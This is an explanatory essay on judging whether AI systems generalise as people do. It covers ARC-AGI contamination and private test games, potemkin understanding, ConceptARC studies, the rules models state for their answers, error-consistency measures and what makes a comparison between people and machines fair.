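Keeping test puzzles secret prevents a model from memorising them, but they may still be familiar if the model has practised on similar ones. The *ARC-AGI-3* paper describes how a developer can provide this practice without seeing the secret puzzles. The developer asks a model to invent and solve puzzles in the style of the public ones, checks the answers with a program, and trains the model on the reasoning that led to correct solutions. The developer can then repeat the process with the improved model. After millions of puzzles, almost any secret puzzle will resemble one the model has practised, so it has little left to work out during the test. In Chollet's terms, the practice adds to the model's prior knowledge, which a test score does not show.

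The foundation believes that something like this has happened with ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2, "either incidentally or intentionally". Its main evidence comes from a test of Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think. The foundation's software gives models the grids as numbers, and the prompt mentioned neither ARC-AGI nor colours. Yet the model's reasoning included "Green (3)" and "Magenta (6)", the correct colours for those numbers, so its training data must have included ARC puzzles.

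This is good evidence of contamination, but it does not show how much practice the model had or how much it helped. ARC-AGI-1 has been public since 2019, so a model could have picked up the colours from articles and discussions online. There is better evidence that practice on such puzzles can raise scores. o3 had trained on public ARC-AGI-1 puzzles before its success in 2024, and the winners of the 2025 competition openly used generated puzzles to train a fairly small model. In 2026 a model with only 76 million parameters scored 35.69% on the public leaderboard of the ARC-AGI-2 competition. It was trained from scratch, with no general pretraining, so most of its skill probably came from practice on similar puzzles.

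#### Private games unlike the public ones

The foundation has responded by making the private tasks different in kind from the public ones. ARC-AGI-2 had about ten public tasks for every private one. ARC-AGI-3 has 25 public games and 110 private ones, and the private games use a wider range of mechanics, with little overlap with those in the public games. Training a model on thousands of generated games in the style of the public set would therefore help it less than before.

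ARC Prize also requires companies to agree not to keep any data from the tests, and plans to replace each version after about a year. It compares public and semi-private scores over time, because a narrowing gap could mean that information about the secret games has leaked. The gap is hard to interpret, however, because the foundation's April paper describes the public games as easier by design, while its current testing policy describes them as harder than the semi-private ones. GPT-5.6 Sol did better on the public games, which would be expected if they were easier but could be a sign of overfitting if they were harder.

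The remedy also doesn't prevent a developer from inventing a wide variety of turn-based games with hidden rules and training a model on them. The foundation calls this domain-specific overfitting and tries to exclude it from its main leaderboard, but relies on companies to say how they trained their models.

This makes it harder to explain why scores rose so quickly. In April the foundation argued that reasoning models do well only in areas where they already have plenty of knowledge and where a program can check their answers during training. People's ability to reason, it said, does not depend on such knowledge. Either the models that score above 97% had relevant practice, perhaps on generated games, or the argument no longer holds for the newest models. The foundation seems to lean towards the second explanation, since it calls Astra's result meaningful progress towards generalisation,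 though not proof of human-level general intelligence.

The contrast with people was probably overstated, since players in Dubey and colleagues' experiment became much slower when the game no longer matched what they knew.

### What other tests with new games could add

Developers can also test models on newly released games. OpenAI cites a demonstration in which GPT-5.6 Sol won a randomised challenge in Slay the Spire 2, a card game that came out after the model's training data ended. A memorised solution could not have helped the model, but the game is a sequel, and its training data probably included a great deal about the original. Purpose-built games allow much more control over what a player already knows.

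Ying and colleagues also want to use purpose-built games, but to test fast learning, generalisation within a game and transfer from one game to the next. ARC-AGI-3 mainly measures fast learning. Its later levels test some generalisation within a game, because they combine mechanics from earlier levels. But it scores each game separately, and its novelty check is meant to limit how much the solution to one game helps with another. Learning to learn, which Lake and colleagues considered essential, therefore has little effect on the score.

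The goals are also more limited than those in the Frostbite thought experiment, because nobody gives a system a different goal once it has finished a game. Evaluators could add such goals to the existing games, but they would need new human baselines.

The foundation is changing direction with its next test. According to Faisal, ARC-AGI-4, which the foundation plans to release in early 2027, will include tasks that require coming up with new ideas as well as applying known ones.

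## If the scores are equal, does it matter whether a system generalises as people do?

Whether a system generalises as people do matters if we use its score to predict how it will do on other tasks. A postal service that wants a machine to read postcodes can test it on a large sample of real envelopes. If the machine makes no more errors than a clerk, nobody needs to know how it would generalise beyond such envelopes. But we usually treat a score on a law exam or a set of puzzles as evidence of a wider ability, and that inference is safer for a person than for a machine, as it is with skill at chess.

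Researchers can test whether a system with human-level performance also generalises as people do by varying the problem, asking for the rule behind an answer, or checking which items the system gets wrong.

### Why a short exam can be enough for a person

*Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) argues that exams work because people misunderstand concepts in a limited number of ways, so examiners can choose a few questions that expose every misunderstanding. For example, someone who thinks the middle line of a haiku has eight syllables instead of seven will define haikus wrongly and write them wrongly.

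More formally, let f be an interpretation of a concept, which sorts possible definitions and examples into valid and invalid ones, and let f* be the correct interpretation. A set of questions S is enough to test people if, for every interpretation f that a person might have,

f(x) = f*(x) for all x in S implies f = f*

The condition does not cover interpretations that no person would have. A language model with such an interpretation could answer every question in S correctly and still be wrong about other cases. Mancoridis and colleagues call this potemkin understanding, after Potemkin villages, which were façades with nothing behind them.

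"Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models" tested seven models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology. The models defined the concepts correctly 94% of the time. When they had defined a concept correctly, they still failed 40% of the time at writing a new example of it and 40% of the time at editing one. They also misclassified about 28% of examples, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. In one case, GPT-4o explained an ABAB rhyme scheme correctly, completed a poem with words that did not rhyme, and then recognised that they did not rhyme.

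These models are much weaker than current ones, so the failure rates are out of date. The argument also assumes that a person who can define a concept can use it, which is plausible for a simple rhyme scheme but less so for iambic pentameter, which many people can define but few can write well. Neither problem affects the logical point that an exam designed for people is a valid test of a model only if the model's possible misunderstandings are like theirs.

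### Testing many variations of one concept

Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute and her colleagues have worked on tests that rely less on this assumption. *The ConceptARC Benchmark* (Moskvichev, Odouard and Mitchell, 2023) uses many different ARC-style puzzles for each concept to make success through shortcuts less likely.

Their test, ConceptARC, covers 16 concepts, such as "inside and outside" and "same and different". Each concept has ten puzzles, with three test grids per puzzle. In one puzzle about sameness, the solver keeps only the objects with the same shape; in another, lines with the same orientation; and in a third, the solver compares the two halves of the grid. The researchers made these puzzles easier than the original ARC puzzles so that a failure would more clearly indicate that the solver had trouble with the concept.

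The 415 people tested had three attempts at each grid. They averaged 91% across the concepts and scored at least 83% on every one. The winning program from the 2020 ARC competition averaged 51%, and GPT-4 averaged 19%. People's mistakes often showed that they had understood the concept. One person copied an object to the right place but deleted the original, while the winning program's answer to the same puzzle showed no sign of copying. This comparison of mistakes is less reliable than the scores, because it depends on how the researchers interpreted a sample of errors.

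Models have improved greatly since then, but their results on a larger version of the test are still uneven. In *ConceptARC at Scale*, Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues (2026) used a program to generate 1,600 new puzzles on the same concepts, with ten test grids each. The best model they tested, Qwen3.5-27B, solved 63% of the grids. It solved at least one grid in 93% of the puzzles but all ten in only 23%.

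Some of this drop is normal. A person who knew every rule but slipped on one grid in 20 would get all ten right only 60% of the time. The model's 23% is far lower, so the model probably either found rules that worked for only some of the grids or often misapplied the right ones. Mondorf and colleagues compared models only with one another, and they chose models with downloadable weights so that others could repeat the work. Their results therefore do not show how people or the strongest commercial models would do.

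The model's difficulties partly resembled people's. It scored lowest on counting, sameness and order, at 33% to 40%. These concepts were also among the five hardest for people in 2023, although people still scored 83% to 88% on them.

Internally, however, the model grouped the puzzles less by these concepts than by what the solver had to do, such as recolour or move an object. Its internal descriptions of two puzzles that shared an operation were closer than those of two that did not in 73% of comparisons. For puzzles that shared a concept, this was true in 64.5% of comparisons, and chance would give 50%. The model seems to have formed abstractions, but not mainly the ones the designers had in mind. We can't tell from this study whether people would group the puzzles differently.

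A good set of variations should include both changes that matter and changes that do not. Kim and Kim (2026), in *Beyond Answers, Traces, and Efficiency*, suggest changing colours or positions while keeping the rule, and changing the rule while keeping the puzzle's appearance. A system that has learned the rule should be unaffected by the first kind of change and respond to the second. They also recommend fixing the number of attempts, because a system that succeeds after several failures may have revised its idea of the rule or just made more guesses.

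### The rule behind a correct answer

Researchers can also ask a system to explain the rule it used. In *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025) did this with three reasoning models on ConceptARC and compared the models' rules with those people gave in the 2023 study. They sorted the rules into those that captured the intended idea, those that fitted the examples in some other way, and those that were wrong.

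In one puzzle, the solver has to pick out the colour in the middle of a row. One person described the rule that way. Claude Sonnet 4, which received the colours as numbers, wrote that the rule was to find the least frequent numbers and return the second smallest. This rule fitted the examples and gave the correct answer, but only because of how the researchers had numbered the colours.

| Solver | Form of the puzzle | Correct grids, first attempt | Correct grids with an unintended or wrong rule |
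|---|---|---|---|
| People | Images | 73% | about 7% |
| o3 | Numbers | 76% | about 27% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Numbers | 60% | about 27% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Numbers | 55% | about 19% |

People and o3 had nearly equal scores, but o3 reached its correct answers by unintended rules much more often. The size of the difference is uncertain because the researchers could not classify about 19% of the rules people gave for correct answers. If all of those had been unintended or wrong, which is unlikely, the human figure would be 26%, almost the same as o3's. People also saw coloured images, so they could not use the numbers.

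A stated rule does not prove how a model reached its answer either, because the model could have written the rule to fit an answer it had found in another way. The grid followed the stated rule in more than 90% of the cases the researchers checked, which makes the rules reasonable evidence.

When the models received images rather than numbers, their scores instead understated how often they had understood the puzzles. o3 got 29% of the grids right but stated the intended rule for 40% of the puzzles. Gemini 2.5 Pro got 6% right and stated the intended rule for 24%. The models often found the rule but could not produce the answer, partly because they misjudged the size of the grid.

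In *PotARCin*, Beger, Yi and Mitchell (2026) tested five newer models on 400 public puzzles from ARC-AGI-1. Besides solving the test grid, each model had to write the rule as a program, judge whether five pairs of grids followed it, invent a new pair, repair a faulty one, and work backwards from an output to a possible input. The models solved 63% to 89% of the test grids but completed all five further tasks for only 21% to 58% of the puzzles.

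The extra tasks also changed the ranking. Kimi K2.5 solved fewer test grids than MiniMax M2.5 (63% against 73%) but completed all five extra tasks almost twice as often (39% against 21%). On 50 new puzzles the researchers made by hand, no model completed all five tasks more than 8% of the time.

Part of the drop is arithmetic, since a system with an independent 90% chance of completing each task would complete all five only 59% of the time. To allow for this, Beger and colleagues retested GPT-5.4 on 20 puzzles it had solved. They found a failure in 25.5% of trials when they set five different tasks, and in 20.2% when they repeated one task five times. Varying the tasks exposed more failures, but most of the effect came from testing more often. The study did not formally test people on the five tasks, so the drop alone is not evidence that models understand the rules less well than people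 do.

### Which items do people and machines get wrong?

Two systems can have the same score and fail on completely different items. Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, proposed a measure of this called error consistency. It compares how often two observers get the same result, both right or both wrong, with how often they would do so by chance. If their accuracies are p₁ and p₂, the agreement expected by chance is

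c_exp = p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)

and error consistency is

κ = (c_obs − c_exp) / (1 − c_exp)

where c_obs is the agreement observed. Suppose two observers each get 80 of 100 images right. Their expected agreement is 0.64 + 0.04 = 0.68, and κ depends on how many of their 20 errors they share.

| Images both get wrong | Images with the same result | κ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | −0.25 |
| 4 | 68 | 0 |
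| 12 | 84 | 0.5 |
| 20 | 100 | 1 |

In one of the 2020 experiments, ten people and a set of image classifiers identified objects in 1,280 pictures that combined the shape of one object with the texture of another. The average κ was 0.33 between two people, but 0.07 between people and ResNet-50, a standard convolutional network. ResNet-50 had a κ of 0.71 with CORnet-S, a network modelled on the brain's visual system. The two networks thus made many of the same mistakes, but shared few mistakes with people beyond what chance would produce.

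That gap has closed on at least one kind of image. *More Accurate, Less Human* (2026) reports that the strongest recent models reach a κ of 0.54 to 0.59 with people on silhouettes, which is higher than the average for two people but within the range of individual observers. But on six tests of reading charts, *Human-centered evaluation of data visualization understanding in vision-language models* (2025) found that the models' error patterns were far less similar to people's than people's were to one another's.

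Error consistency works badly when accuracies differ. *Quantifying task-relevant representational similarity using decision variable correlation* (2025) attributes at least part of the low consistency between people and networks in the earlier results to their different accuracies. If a person gets 75% of the images right and a model gets them all right, they have the same result on 75% of the images. This is exactly the expected agreement, so κ is 0 whichever images the person missed. *Low-Pass Filtering Improves Behavioral Alignment of Vision Models* (2026) explains that κ approaches 0 for any model as its accuracy approaches 100%. A low κ for a nearly perfect model is therefore not evidence about how it sees.

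### The case for ignoring human-likeness

Engineers did not build aircraft by copying birds, and this comparison suggests that a good result is enough. Some evidence from vision supports this. *LAION-C* (Li, Klein and colleagues, 2025) tested 58 vision models and 19 people on photographs distorted in six highly artificial ways that were unlikely to occur even in training data from the web, such as rebuilding a photograph from small unrelated pictures or covering it with geometric shapes. People had 2.5 seconds to look at each image. The best models matched or beat the best people, but the models' error consistency with people was only between 0.15 and 0.45.

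So a model can cope with unfamiliar distortions without making the mistakes people make. Better training may even make models less like brains, since the 2025 study of decision variables found that networks trained on richer data resembled brains less by its measure. Both findings come from comparing existing models that differ in many ways, so they do not show what would happen if developers made one of these models more human-like and changed nothing else. That experiment would test whether human-like representations help a system learn from few examples or cope with change.

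People are also a poor model to copy in some areas. Ilievski and colleagues give stereotyping as an example of human overgeneralisation, and prior knowledge misled the players who went straight to the princess and missed the hidden rewards. A system that generalised exactly as people do would share these faults. But the 2016 standard only requires a system to do the range of things people can do after little experience. A system could meet that standard with an error consistency (κ) of 0, because κ measures whether it makes the same mistakes as people.

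In *On the Measure of a Model*, Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025) object for a different reason. They doubt that evaluators should try to measure intelligence at all, because researchers disagree about what it is and tests of it predict practical performance poorly. They compared models' scores on ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2 with the same models' results on LMArena, which ranks models by human preference, and on tests of question answering, coding and extracting information from text. Models with higher ARC scores did not always do better on the other tests. This evidence is thin, because there are only two charts and the preferences LMArena records are not the same as usefulness.

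Dhar and colleagues would measure generality instead, which they define as average performance over a wide range of tasks:

E(M) = average over tasks t from Q of f_M(t)

Here f_M(t) is model M's performance on task t, from 0 to 1, and Q is the distribution of tasks. They illustrate the idea with engineers who build sports robots. A robot designed only for handball and badminton does well at both but fails at polo, while one designed for the whole range of sports can play all three. On this view, evaluators can check what a system can do without assuming that it has a single underlying ability.

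An average can hide failures on easy tasks, so they also look at how success changes with difficulty. If ψ(h) is the success rate on tasks of difficulty h, and h̄ is the average difficulty weighted by success, the spread S and the generality measure Γ are

S² = ∫ (h − h̄)² ψ(h) dh and Γ = 1/S

A system that solves all the easy tasks before it starts to fail has a smaller spread than one with the same number of successes scattered across difficulties. But Γ cannot rank systems by itself. A system that solves everything up to difficulty 1 and nothing beyond has a Γ of about 3.5, while one that solves everything up to difficulty 10 has a Γ of only 0.11, although it can do everything the first can. Evaluators would have to report Γ together with the difficulty a system can handle.

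Measuring breadth is sensible for choosing a useful model, but the result depends on who picks the tasks, as it does with Chollet's formula. The measure also ignores how much data a system was trained on, so a system that had trained on every task in Q could score as well as one that had worked them out from a few examples.

### The case for human-like generalisation

People who work with AI systems constantly have to make such predictions. If a colleague explains that the answer is the middle colour, you can expect them to answer correctly for a longer row or different colours. A system that relies on the second-smallest colour code may fail in both cases, and you couldn't have predicted this from its correct answers.

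Ilievski and colleagues make a similar but broader argument. They want people and machines to compensate for each other's weaknesses, so people must be able to assess a system's answers and see the reasons for them. They report that in many fields, teams of people and AI currently do worse than the best person or the best model alone. For effective teamwork, they think it is enough that what the system has learned matches human concepts, even if it doesn't reach its conclusions as people do.

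Their argument does not favour human-like mistakes. In the example of two observers who each get 20 of 100 images wrong, suppose one is a model and the other is a person checking its answers. If their errors are unrelated, they are both wrong on only four images, and when only one is wrong, their disagreement can usually alert the person to a problem. If they make the same errors, they are both wrong on all 20 images and the check is useless.

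A good partner should therefore apply concepts in ways people can predict but make different mistakes from them. Human-like generalisation is only one way to make a system predictable. A pocket calculator works nothing like a person doing sums, yet people rely on it because they know what it can do. It is harder to give a general-purpose model such clear limits, so the argument for human-like generalisation is stronger for these models than for specialised tools.

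### What makes a comparison fair?

Cognitive scientists distinguish performance, what someone does on a test, from competence, the ability the test is meant to measure. A student who knows algebra and misreads the question has the competence but performs badly. Beger and colleagues note that Chaz Firestone, and later Raphaël Millière and Charles Rathkopf, have argued for making this distinction when evaluating AI. The distinction implies that people and machines should have equally clear instructions and equal opportunities to practise, and that neither should lose marks for a limitation unrelated to the ability being tested.

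Even the number of attempts allowed can reverse a comparison between people and a model. On ConceptARC, people scored 91% with three attempts and 73% with one. o3's best score with one attempt was 77%, which is below the human score for three attempts. The fair comparison is with the human score for one attempt, and there o3 did slightly better.

Scores also depend on effort. Moskvichev and colleagues excluded 67 of their 482 participants for failing simple checks or giving empty or nonsensical explanations. This was reasonable, because a person who does not try reveals little about what people can do. The same reasoning applies to models. In the *PotARCin* tests, models were generally run at low reasoning effort to save money, so their scores may understate what they can do.

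It is often difficult to remove an irrelevant obstacle without giving an unfair advantage. Without extra tools, o3 solved 77% of the ConceptARC grids when they were presented as numbers but only 6% when they were presented as images. The lower score mostly reflects poor vision, which is irrelevant if the aim is to measure abstract reasoning. Numbers avoid that problem, but they have an order that colours lack, and some of the models' unintended rules relied on it. Evaluators could keep the numbers but assign them to colours at random for each grid, so that a rule that used their order would usually fail.

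Whether an obstacle is irrelevant depends on what the evaluator wants to know. Poor vision is irrelevant to whether a model can grasp the concept of sameness, but not to whether it can inspect parts on a production line. Careless slips do not show that a person or a model lacks the concept, but an employer who needs correct answers still has to count them.
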